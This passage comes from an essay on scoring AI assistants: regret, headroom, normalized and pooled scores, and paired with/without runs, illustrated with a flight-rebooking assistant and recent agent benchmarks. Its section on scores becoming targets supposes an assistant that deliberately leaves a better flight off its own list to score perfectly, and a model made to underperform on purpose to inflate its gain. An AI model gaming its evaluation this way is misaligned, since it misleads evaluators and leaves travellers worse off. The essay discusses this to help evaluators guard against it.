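| Spread of the results | 24.6 hours | 260 hours |
| Best minus second best | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Best minus doing nothing | 20 hours | 20 hours |

Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure has "significant limitations", such as its sensitivity to the number of possible actions. The table shows how serious this could be for an assistant with many tools. If the assistant could also send away the second traveller's passport, the best-minus-worst stakes would be 716 hours for the first traveller and 697 for the second. Weights based on these figures would be almost equal, so they would no longer distinguish a traveller the assistant can help from one it can't.

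Subtracting the second-best action's score from the best action's ignores disasters, but it can understate how much the choice matters. If the two best flights both arrive four hours late, the difference is zero, although any other choice would delay the traveller by at least five hours. Best minus doing nothing is the most suitable weight for helpfulness scores, because it measures how much good the assistant could do. An evaluator who wants to know how much damage the assistant could do should report best minus worst separately.

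Other researchers have found that important states, in this sense, are not always the ones they need. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows people what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. States chosen by differences in Q-values proved unsuitable for this, because the agents returned immediately to their original path after one different action. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) looks for the intermediate goals that an agent heads towards, such as the doorway out of a room. These need not be the states where the choice matters most. In Mrs. Pacman, for example, a player has an important choice when a ghost is very close, but that state is not a goal the player should head towards.

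The values in these measures also come from the agent itself. A self-driving car that doesn't realize it must stop at a red light will not count the red light as critical. Huang and colleagues treat such omissions as useful warnings for the people who supervise a robot. But an evaluator scoring an assistant needs values from an independent source, or the assistant's blind spots will receive no weight. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) measures importance by how strongly a policy favours some actions over others. The same objection applies there, since an assistant can be very confident about a choice that makes no difference.

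### How often the choice matters

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a choice matters for language-model agents that use tools. They saved 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks. At each point, the agent could take up to four kinds of action: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. For each permitted kind, they copied the situation, forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, and then let it finish the task as usual. The utility was 1 for success, minus penalties for the interaction and for making an irreversible change without the required authorization.

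Liu, Jiao and colleagues found that the choice of action made no difference at 12.6% of the decision points. Always choosing the kind of action with the best recorded result scored 0.111 higher on average than following the best single habit, which was usually to look something up. The whole gain came from the 47.2% of points where the two approaches differed, and it averaged about 0.23 there. At the remaining 40% or so, the choice mattered but the habit was already right.

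So decisions that matter are not rare, at least on these tasks. But luck probably exaggerates the gain, because Liu, Jiao and colleagues ran each option only once for these figures, and the perfect chooser picks the best option after seeing the results. When they repeated the procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points the runs shared. The figures also err in the other direction, because the agent can recover from a bad forced turn, which makes the choice look less important than it would if the agent persisted with it.

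These measurements allow a relative score for SURE-Act, a program that Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained to choose the kind of action for the agent. On a scale where the best single habit scores 0 and the perfect chooser scores 1, SURE-Act scored about 0.08, because it gained 0.0092 out of a possible 0.1107. On 89 families of tasks that were new to the program, the measured gain was zero, with a standard error of 0.0003. The lower headroom on these tasks, 0.038, cannot explain the failure, because capturing the same 8% would have produced a gain of 0.0031, about ten times the standard error. An evaluator can make the same check whenever an assistant's gains shrink on a new set of tasks.

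### Good help when nothing can be improved

When an assistant can't improve the result, it can still tell the person so early, avoid wasting their time and money, and leave things no worse. The right behaviour depends on why it can't improve the result. A traveller who already has a good seat may need no message at all. One stranded by a storm needs to know soon that no flight will leave before tomorrow. If another airline has a seat that the assistant can't book, the traveller needs to hear about it while it is still available.

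Some of this help is missing from the score only because the utility leaves it out. A traveller who learns at once that the airport is closed can sleep at home rather than risk a night at the gate. If the utility counted hours spent waiting at the airport as well as lateness, the headroom might be ten hours instead of one, and an ordinary relative score would work. If the evaluator can't express such benefits in the same units as the outcome, separate measures are better.

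*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores restraint separately from help given, using a simulated household robot that assists people with different physical abilities. The "helping rate" is how often the robot helped when a person needed it. The "helping necessity" is the share of the robot's completed goals that the person could not have completed alone, and is 0 if the overall task fails. In training, the robot gained 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but lost 30 if the person could have done it alone, so unnecessary help led to a net loss of 10 points.

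A robot trained with this penalty from the start completed only 18% of tasks, compared with 42% for one trained without it. When the robot learned to help first and trained with the penalty later, helping necessity rose to 0.50, compared with 0.46 after the same further training without the penalty. The success rate was about 48% either way. The results suggest that a robot can learn some restraint without becoming much less useful. However, the people were simulated, and the penalty is based on an untested assumption about how much people dislike unneeded help.

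Helping necessity is undefined when the person can do everything, because an ideal robot then completes no goals and the measure becomes 0/0. Cao and colleagues left out seven combinations of task and ability in which the person could finish alone, so their test doesn't include the cases where the robot should do nothing. The measure is also 0 whenever the task fails, so good behaviour earns no credit when success is impossible.

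*Agents' Last Doubt* gives a further reason to value restraint. When SURE-Act overruled the agent at 93% of decision points, the agent's overall score fell by 0.071. Liu, Jiao and colleagues then made SURE-Act hand back control after it proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this change, it intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034. The gain is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero when the calculation allows for differences between task families. Even with fewer interventions, the agent triggered more serious errors than it did without SURE-Act.

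On the new families of tasks, SURE-Act picked the single worst permitted action 9% of the time, compared with 31% for random choice and 5% for always looking something up. A relative score based on the gain would have been about zero on these tasks, yet the program had clearly learned something about avoiding harm. The comparison also shows that a cautious fixed rule can be safer than a trained program.

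For each task below a declared level of headroom, the evaluator of the rebooking assistant could record:

- how many minutes passed before the traveller learned how little was possible, and whether what the assistant told them was true
- how much of the traveller's time and money the assistant used
- how many hours later than with no help the traveller arrived, if the assistant made things worse

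Suppose one assistant tells the second traveller within two minutes that the best flight saves only an hour, and another asks fifteen questions before telling them the same thing. If the traveller declines the flight, both assistants score 0 on lateness, but they score differently on the first two measures.

A flawed scoring rule can also reward giving up. Liu, Jiao and colleagues tried to repeat their study on τ²-bench, cutting each trial short after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark gives zero to any conversation that stops prematurely. Handing the case to a human ended the conversation properly, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The programs trained on these results chose to hand over at all 6,771 decisions in the evaluation. Liu, Jiao and colleagues recognized that their own grading had caused this and drew no conclusion about the programs' ability.

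If all the test cases are hopeless, even an honest grader can favour an assistant that calls every case hopeless. *Agents' Last Doubt* mentions two tests of related behaviour. When2Call includes requests where an agent should admit that it cannot answer, and FAIL-TALMS includes ones where the necessary tool is unavailable. For the rebooking assistant, the evaluator could pair the second traveller with another who sends the same request but could get a seat and arrive 4 hours late. As in *AgentAbstain*, the assistant would get credit only if it both told the second traveller that little can be done and found the seat for the other.

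## Comparing relative scores with absolute outcomes

An evaluator could skip the references and report how late travellers arrive on average. If assistants are tested on the same tasks, this average often ranks them in the same order as a relative score does. When the orders differ, it is because the relative score divides by headroom.

### When regret adds nothing to the ranking

Suppose several assistants face the same n tasks, and the evaluator uses the same upper reference Uᵢ for all of them on task i. If an assistant achieves a utility of xᵢ on task i, its mean regret is

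(1/n) Σ (Uᵢ − xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ Uᵢ − (1/n) Σ xᵢ

The first term on the right is the same for every assistant, so the assistant with the lowest mean regret always has the best mean outcome. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), which studies how to send each task to the most suitable of several AI agents, uses the same identity to turn a limit on total regret into a guarantee about the total quality of the work.

Errors in the upper references cannot change this ranking either. If the evaluator overestimates the best result on one task by 3 hours, every assistant's total regret rises by 3 hours.

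Now let A and B be two assistants and Hᵢ the headroom on task i. The difference between their mean relative scores is

(1/n) Σ (xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ) / Hᵢ

If every task has the same headroom, the order is again that of the mean outcomes. Otherwise an hour counts for more on tasks with less headroom, which can reverse the order. Take the two travellers with 20 hours and 1 hour of headroom:

| | First traveller | Second traveller | Mean lateness | Mean regret | Mean score | Pooled score |
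| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | saves 15 hours | saves 0 hours | 16.5 hours | 3 hours | 0.375 | 15/21 = 0.71 |
| Assistant B | saves 12 hours | saves 1 hour | 17.5 hours | 4 hours | 0.80 | 13/21 = 0.62 |

Assistant A saves more hours in total, but B has more than twice its mean score. B saves three fewer hours than A for the first traveller and scores 0.15 points lower, but it saves one more hour for the second and scores a whole point higher. Even if the evaluator divides each regret by at least 5 hours, B stays slightly ahead, with 0.80 to A's 0.775.

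The pooled score ranks assistants in the same order as the mean outcome because it divides every assistant's total by the same 21 hours. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a measure of this type to judge learned decision rules. The measure divides the mean regret by the mean range between the best and worst options, so choices that matter less still count for less, and it ranks the rules in the same order as their mean outcomes.

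GRPO, a common method for training AI models, is a close parallel. The model answers each problem several times, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the marks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that only the division changes what the training aims at. If a fraction p of the model's answers are right, an improvement in p counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raised the share of the training signal that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

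All this assumes that the assistants work on the same tasks. Suppose instead that one works on a stormy day and another on a clear day, and that on either day doing nothing means arriving 24 hours late. On the stormy day, the best bookings average 18 hours late, and the first assistant's travellers arrive 19 hours late. On the clear day, the best bookings average 4 hours late, and the second assistant's travellers arrive 9 hours late. The second assistant has the better outcomes, but it delivered only 15/20 of the possible improvement, while the first delivered 5/6. The relative score gives information that the outcomes can't. It still doesn't measure skill alone, because the best of three remaining seats may be easier to find than the best of three hundred.

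### RegretBench: a case where the utility does the work

RegretBench reports outcomes, regret and normalized regret for the same models, so it can show how much normalizing matters in practice. Ta and colleagues built it from existing collections of ambiguous requests: 4,836 questions that use a name shared by several people or things, 1,451 questions whose answers depend on an unstated condition, and 377 product searches. They kept a request only if a reader could see the ambiguity in the question itself. For example, they kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several famous scientists had that name, but excluded a question about what Neymar is known for because nearly everyone would mean the footballer.

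The simulated user is equally likely to have any of a request's possible meanings in mind, and a language model writes the user's replies. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for finding the right meaning and loses an amount proportional to the number of tokens it writes. It also loses reward if it asks questions that don't help to separate the meanings, asks questions after the meaning is clear, fails to commit in time, or gets an uncertain or off-topic reply from the user.

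A relative score of 1 again means matching the benchmark's planner, and 0 means doing no better than the best immediate answer. These are some of the results on the first two kinds of request, with a cooperative user:

| Model | Right meaning | Message cost | Penalties | Reward | Regret | Normalized regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.563 |
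| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.337 | 0.582 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 | 0.372 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning on | 71.1% | 0.114 | 0.032 | 0.566 | 0.430 | 0.746 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.565 | 0.431 | 0.745 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.972 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout differ in normalized regret even though they succeed about equally often. Reward, which is an absolute measure like success rate, also separates them, with Scout scoring 0.22 lower. Scout's longer messages account for about 0.106 of that gap and its penalties for 0.116, while its slightly higher success rate narrows the gap by 0.002.

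We can check this by leaving out the costs and counting only whether the meaning is right. The planner's average reward is close to 1 and that of an immediate answer is about 0.42, so the two models' relative scores would be about 0.64 and 0.65. Dividing by headroom separates the models only if the utility already does.

Ta and colleagues tested 16 models and settings. Ranking them by reward gives the same order as ranking them by normalized regret, except that Qwen 3.5 Flash with reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick, which are almost tied, swap places. The rankings probably agree because headroom varies little between requests. A guess among n equally likely meanings is right 1/n of the time, so the headroom is roughly 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two meanings and 0.8 for five, a much smaller spread than between 1 hour and 20 hours.

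Adding a model's reward to its regret gives the planner's average reward. The sum is between 0.995 and 0.998 for 15 of the 16 rows. It is 0.90 for K2-V2, so that row may cover different requests or contain an error. Even the small variation among the other 15 rows can change a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher reward than GPT 4.1 but also has higher regret, which couldn't happen if the planner's average reward were the same for both.

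A reward above 0.99 also means that the planner loses almost no reward for its messages, whereas the model that lost the least lost 0.099. A model that has to write its questions and answers as sentences probably can't match this, so the relative scores understate how well the models did.

Normalizing is more informative when the kind of request changes. Qwen 3.5 Flash had a reward of 0.43 both with users who gave vague replies and on the product searches. Its normalized regret was 0.96 with the vague replies and 1.07 on the searches, so the same reward was slightly better than an immediate answer in the first case and slightly worse in the second.

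The utility still matters more than the normalization. When Ta and colleagues added an example of a good conversation to Qwen 3.5 Flash's instructions, the model found the right meaning less often (69.3% of the time, down from 71.1%), but its reward rose slightly because it wrote less and incurred fewer penalties. Whether the model became more helpful depends on what the user's time is worth. Ta and colleagues point out that when the stakes are high, an extra confirmation may be better than a short conversation.

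### Assistants with different permissions

One assistant can book only the airline that cancelled. It gets the traveller there 9 hours late, the best it could do, and scores 15/15 = 1.00. Another can also book other airlines and trains. It gets the traveller there 4 hours late, although a train would have arrived only 2 hours late, and scores 20/22 = 0.91. The traveller would prefer the second assistant. The first also does better on regret, with 0 hours against 2, because the two assistants no longer share an upper reference and the proof doesn't apply.

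The easiest correction is to score both assistants against the wider set of actions. The first assistant then scores 15/22 = 0.68 and the second still scores 0.91. This is fair if the evaluator is comparing the assistants with their tools included, but not if the evaluator wants to know which underlying model chooses better.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, ask evaluators to state in advance what the candidate is, which components belong to it, and which stay fixed. They draw an analogy with motor racing. An engine test bench compares engines, but a lap time also depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy, so a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better. Similarly, a model can do better in one agent than another because the surrounding software stores more of the conversation, or repairs a badly written tool request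 instead of rejecting it.

An airline choosing a model for its existing rebooking system should give every model the same tools, and can then compare arrival times. A traveller choosing between finished rebooking assistants should let each use its own tools, and can also compare arrival times. Scoring each assistant against its own permitted actions helps show whether its operator is getting the most from those permissions, but those scores shouldn't be used to rank assistants.

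References can differ even when the tools are the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an aggregate score that places each benchmark result between a lower and an upper reference. Its developers replaced the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and they warn that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if the scores use the same references.

*TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, gives 1 to the best model tested in each competition and 0 to the worst. One disadvantage of this is that a third competitor can decide which of two others wins. On the two travellers, assistants A and B would tie at 0.5, since each is best once and worst once. Now add a third assistant:

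| Third assistant's results | A's mean score | B's mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours late for the first traveller, 24 for the second | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 12 hours late for the first traveller, 72 for the second | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A's and B's bookings are unchanged. The third assistant's blunder widens the scale for one traveller, so the difference between A's and B's scores for that traveller almost disappears, and their scores for the other traveller determine the result.

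### Severe harm and deployment

A relative score deliberately leaves out the size of the outcome, so the kitchen robot of Freedman and colleagues could earn the same perfect score for saving two steps as for saving eight. An airline deciding where to deploy an assistant also needs to know how much time it saves. If an assistant achieves 95% of a possible 10-minute saving on one type of case and 40% of a possible 20-hour saving on another, it saves travellers 9.5 minutes in the first and 8 hours in the second.

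The range score leaves out the size of the difference between outcomes, which is more serious when an outcome is harmful. *A General Calibrated Regret Metric for Detecting and Mitigating Human-Robot Interaction Failures* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) compares two mistakes by a self-driving car that can either go straight or change lanes. In the first, the car changes lanes on an empty road for no reason and wastes a little effort. In the second, it goes straight and passes dangerously close to a deer, which carries a penalty of 100. The car picked the worse of its two options both times, so its range score is 0 in each case.

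Nakamura and colleagues want a measure that treats both mistakes as failures, because they are looking for mispredictions worth retraining on. So they replace the rewards with the probability that a good driver would choose each action. They calculate nearly equal regret for the two mistakes, but this seems to be an error, because their formula gives a lane change with a tiny downside a regret close to 0 and the near miss a regret close to 1. Treating the mistakes equally may help to find faults in a driving program, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether the car is safe enough for the road.

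Suppose the rebooking assistant normally makes the 9-hour booking, which saves 15 hours compared with doing nothing. Sometimes, though, it sends away the traveller's passport, which makes the traveller 720 hours late and loses 696 hours by the same comparison. Travellers are worse off on average than with no help if the assistant sends away the passport on more than 15/711 of trips, or about one in 47.

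When this happens once in 100 trips, the average traveller arrives 16 hours late instead of 24, so the assistant passes this test. Its average score is 0.39 on a scale where doing nothing scores zero, which looks mediocre but not alarming. But one traveller in a hundred arrives a month late, and an airline could reasonably refuse to accept that, whatever the average. The airline would do better to set a limit on the rate of severe harm first, then compare averages only among assistants that meet it.

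Some tests raise negative scores to 0, which hides harm, as *FML-bench* (2026) does for AI research agents. Averages can also hide how reliable an agent is. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task three times and measures separately how often an agent succeeds every time and how often it succeeds at least once. The first figure matters when a failure is expensive, and the second shows what retrying could achieve. The benchmark also reports the cost per successful run, which includes money spent on failed runs and is close to what a business would want to know.

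### Measuring the difference an assistant makes

Another approach is to measure how much better people do with the assistant than without it, and leave out the best achievable result. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue for this after reviewing 28 cases in which AI systems did well on tests but disappointed in use. One was a hospital model for predicting sepsis, which missed 67% of cases despite strong results in its internal validation. Their definition is

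difference made = capability after using the AI − capability before

They call this quantity utility, though it is closer to added value. "Before" can have two meanings. To measure immediate help, the evaluator compares the person with the AI to the same person without it at the same time. To measure lasting change, the evaluator compares what the person can do unaided after a period of use with what they could do unaided at the start. Suppose a traveller working alone can find a seat that arrives 12 hours late, and with the assistant finds one that arrives 9 hours late. The immediate difference is 3 hours. If the assistant is out of service a year later and the traveller, out of practice, arrives 16 hours late, the lasting difference is −4 hours, which a relative score of the assistant's bookings would not show.

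Mondal and Bhardwaj also want evaluators to keep separate results for different people and abilities, and to combine them only when a decision requires one number. In their words, "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". The same objection applies to any average of relative scores.

Measuring a difference is practical because nobody has to estimate the upper reference, but it doesn't show whether 3 hours saved is nearly all the time that could have been saved or very little of it. The evaluator also has to find out what would have happened without the assistant, which is slow with people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) needed 46 physicians to complete 16 rounds each to get 736 paired decisions. As its title indicates, average accuracy can rise while physicians also place misplaced trust in the model, so the average difference isn't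 enough here either.

With software, the evaluator can run the same task twice. Several recent tests do this for "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can open when it needs them. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, describe one called SkillTester. It runs each task once without the skill and once with it, and scores the pair as follows:

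| What happened | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never opened the skill, or failed with it | 0 |
| The agent succeeded with the skill but not without it | 100 |
| Both runs succeeded at equal cost | 50 |
| Both runs succeeded, and the skill made the run cheaper | 50 to 100 |
| Both runs succeeded, and the skill made the run more expensive | 20 to 50 |

Halving both the tokens and the time used gives a score of 75, and doubling both gives 35. The rule about opening the skill is sensible because a skill could otherwise get credit for something the agent did without it.

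However, this score can't go below 0, and a skill that breaks a working task gets the same 0 as one that fails to fix a failing task. Suppose an agent completes eight tasks out of ten without any skill. A skill that changes nothing scores 50 on those eight and 0 on the other two, an average of 40. A second skill fixes the two failures but breaks four of the other tasks. It scores 100 on two tasks, 50 on four and 0 on four. Its average is also 40, but the agent now completes only six tasks. The change in success rate is 0 for the first skill and −20 percentage points for the second.

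Luck also affects scores based on single runs. If an agent completes a task half the time, a useless skill will earn 100 on it in a quarter of the tests. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) avoids both problems for programming tasks. It takes the plain difference, treats negative values as interference, and checks whether a skill's ten differences point in one direction more consistently than chance would produce.

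SkillTester tests security separately by trying to make the skill do something unsafe. It runs three groups of these tests and averages their pass rates. It doesn't weight the tests by severity, so leaking a live password can lower the score by the same amount as a far less serious failure. However, a skill needs a perfect score to be labeled "Pass".

Ranking systems by outcome, improvement or relative score can put a different system first each time. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 87 tasks, with and without expert-written skills. It also reports the normalized gain, which is the improvement divided by the gap between the result without skills and 100%. Every task comes with a solution that passes its tests, so 100% is possible in principle.

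| Model and software | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | **67.3%** | 15.8 points | 32.6% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | **25.7 points** | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 points | **38.7%** |

The first row is the best choice for someone who wants the work done. The other two columns matter to someone deciding whether to write skills for a system they already use. When three of the systems wrote their own skills, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, so the average benefit of the experts' skills is little evidence of how much skills help in general.

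A measured difference also depends on the scoring method. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found that under loose scoring, skills raised completion by a similar amount for every model, 5.1% to 7.4%. Under strict scoring, the gains ranged from 5.8% to 19.2%, and models that were already better gained much more. The choice of scoring method therefore affects whether skills appear to help strong models most.

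### If the score becomes a target

Once a score affects sales or bonuses, people will look for ways to raise it without helping anybody. Some of these ways work on relative scores but not on absolute outcomes.

A developer can choose tasks on which the best option is also the first on the list, so that an assistant scores 1.00 with very little skill. If the main figure is a mean of relative scores, a developer can also concentrate on tasks with little headroom, since saving the second traveller one hour raises the mean as much as saving the first traveller twenty.

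Li, Liu and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, because such tasks carry little information. But rejecting them probably makes the average gain from skills larger than it would be on ordinary work.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a ranking. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the typical model would need training on 13 tasks if the ranking used the mean score, 12 with the median, and 22 with the average share of other models beaten on each task. The last rule is hard to manipulate because it ignores the size of each win or loss, so a huge gain on a few tasks can't make up for many losses. But this means it also ignores how large a failure is, which makes it a poor measure of harm.

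Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a company's highest score on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, appears to correlate with how many models it has released. The best of many attempts benefits from luck, though better companies may also release more models.

Somebody else can guard against both kinds of selection by drawing the tasks at random from real requests, keeping them secret until the test, and publishing every submission. A pooled score removes the special reward for tasks with little headroom.

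A developer can raise an assistant's relative score by narrowing the declared action set, as an airline does if it leaves out its competitors' flights. The airline could raise the score just as much by disconnecting the assistant from the other sellers, but no traveller would arrive earlier and some might arrive later. An assistant can also narrow its own options by letting a good seat go, so the evaluator has to measure the headroom at the start.

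The evaluator can defend against this by defining the action set from the user's point of view and keeping it the same for every assistant. Reporting the arrival times also helps, because removing options can't improve the best achievable result. If the relative score rises after a change in permissions but travellers arrive no earlier, something other than better help caused the rise.

The tested assistant can influence which actions serve as the best and worst references. If the evaluator relies on the assistant's own list of available bookings, an assistant that overlooks the 4-hour flight will also leave it off the list and score 1.00. An assistant with information about how the scoring works could leave the flight off deliberately.

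Developers can manipulate the lower reference too. GPT-5.5's normalized gain in the table above is 32.6%. If its developer had deliberately made it complete only 40% of the tasks without skills, instead of 51.5%, the normalized gain would have been (67.3 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 45.5%, although users would get the same results. If the worst competitor sets the zero, a company could enter a deliberately bad assistant to lower the zero on tasks where its main product is weak, which would raise that product's score.

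Evaluators should therefore get both references from a program or person independent of the developer, and fix them before the test. The tested model may still suggest options, as long as the evaluator checks them and uses them only to raise the upper reference. Baselines are harder to protect, but evaluators can help by comparing the model's performance without the skill or tool to its results in other tests where its developer had a reason to make it do well.

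### Which measure suits which decision

| Decision | Main measure | What to report beside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A traveller chooses between finished assistants | Mean arrival time on the same trips, each with its own tools | The worst results, and how often they occur |
| An airline chooses a model for its existing system | Mean arrival time on the same trips, with the same tools | Cost per successful booking |
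| An airline decides whether to deploy an assistant at all | Hours saved compared with what happens now | The rate of severe harm, with a limit set in advance |
| An operator decides whether to add a tool or a skill | The difference between paired runs with and without it | How much it raises the best achievable result |
| An evaluator compares assistants that handled different trips | Pooled relative score, with references found in the same way | The headroom on each set of trips |
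| A developer looks for an assistant's mistakes | Regret on each task and each step | The relative score, to separate poor choices from hopeless cases |

Of the two assistants described at the start, an airline that values every hour equally should choose A, which saved 15 hours in total, while B saved 13. But A's developer should look first at the 5 hours lost on the first traveller, and then at why A did nothing for the second. If A turns out to ignore every traveller who has only an hour to gain, and the airline has thousands of such travellers, two trips were too few to choose between the assistants by any measure.
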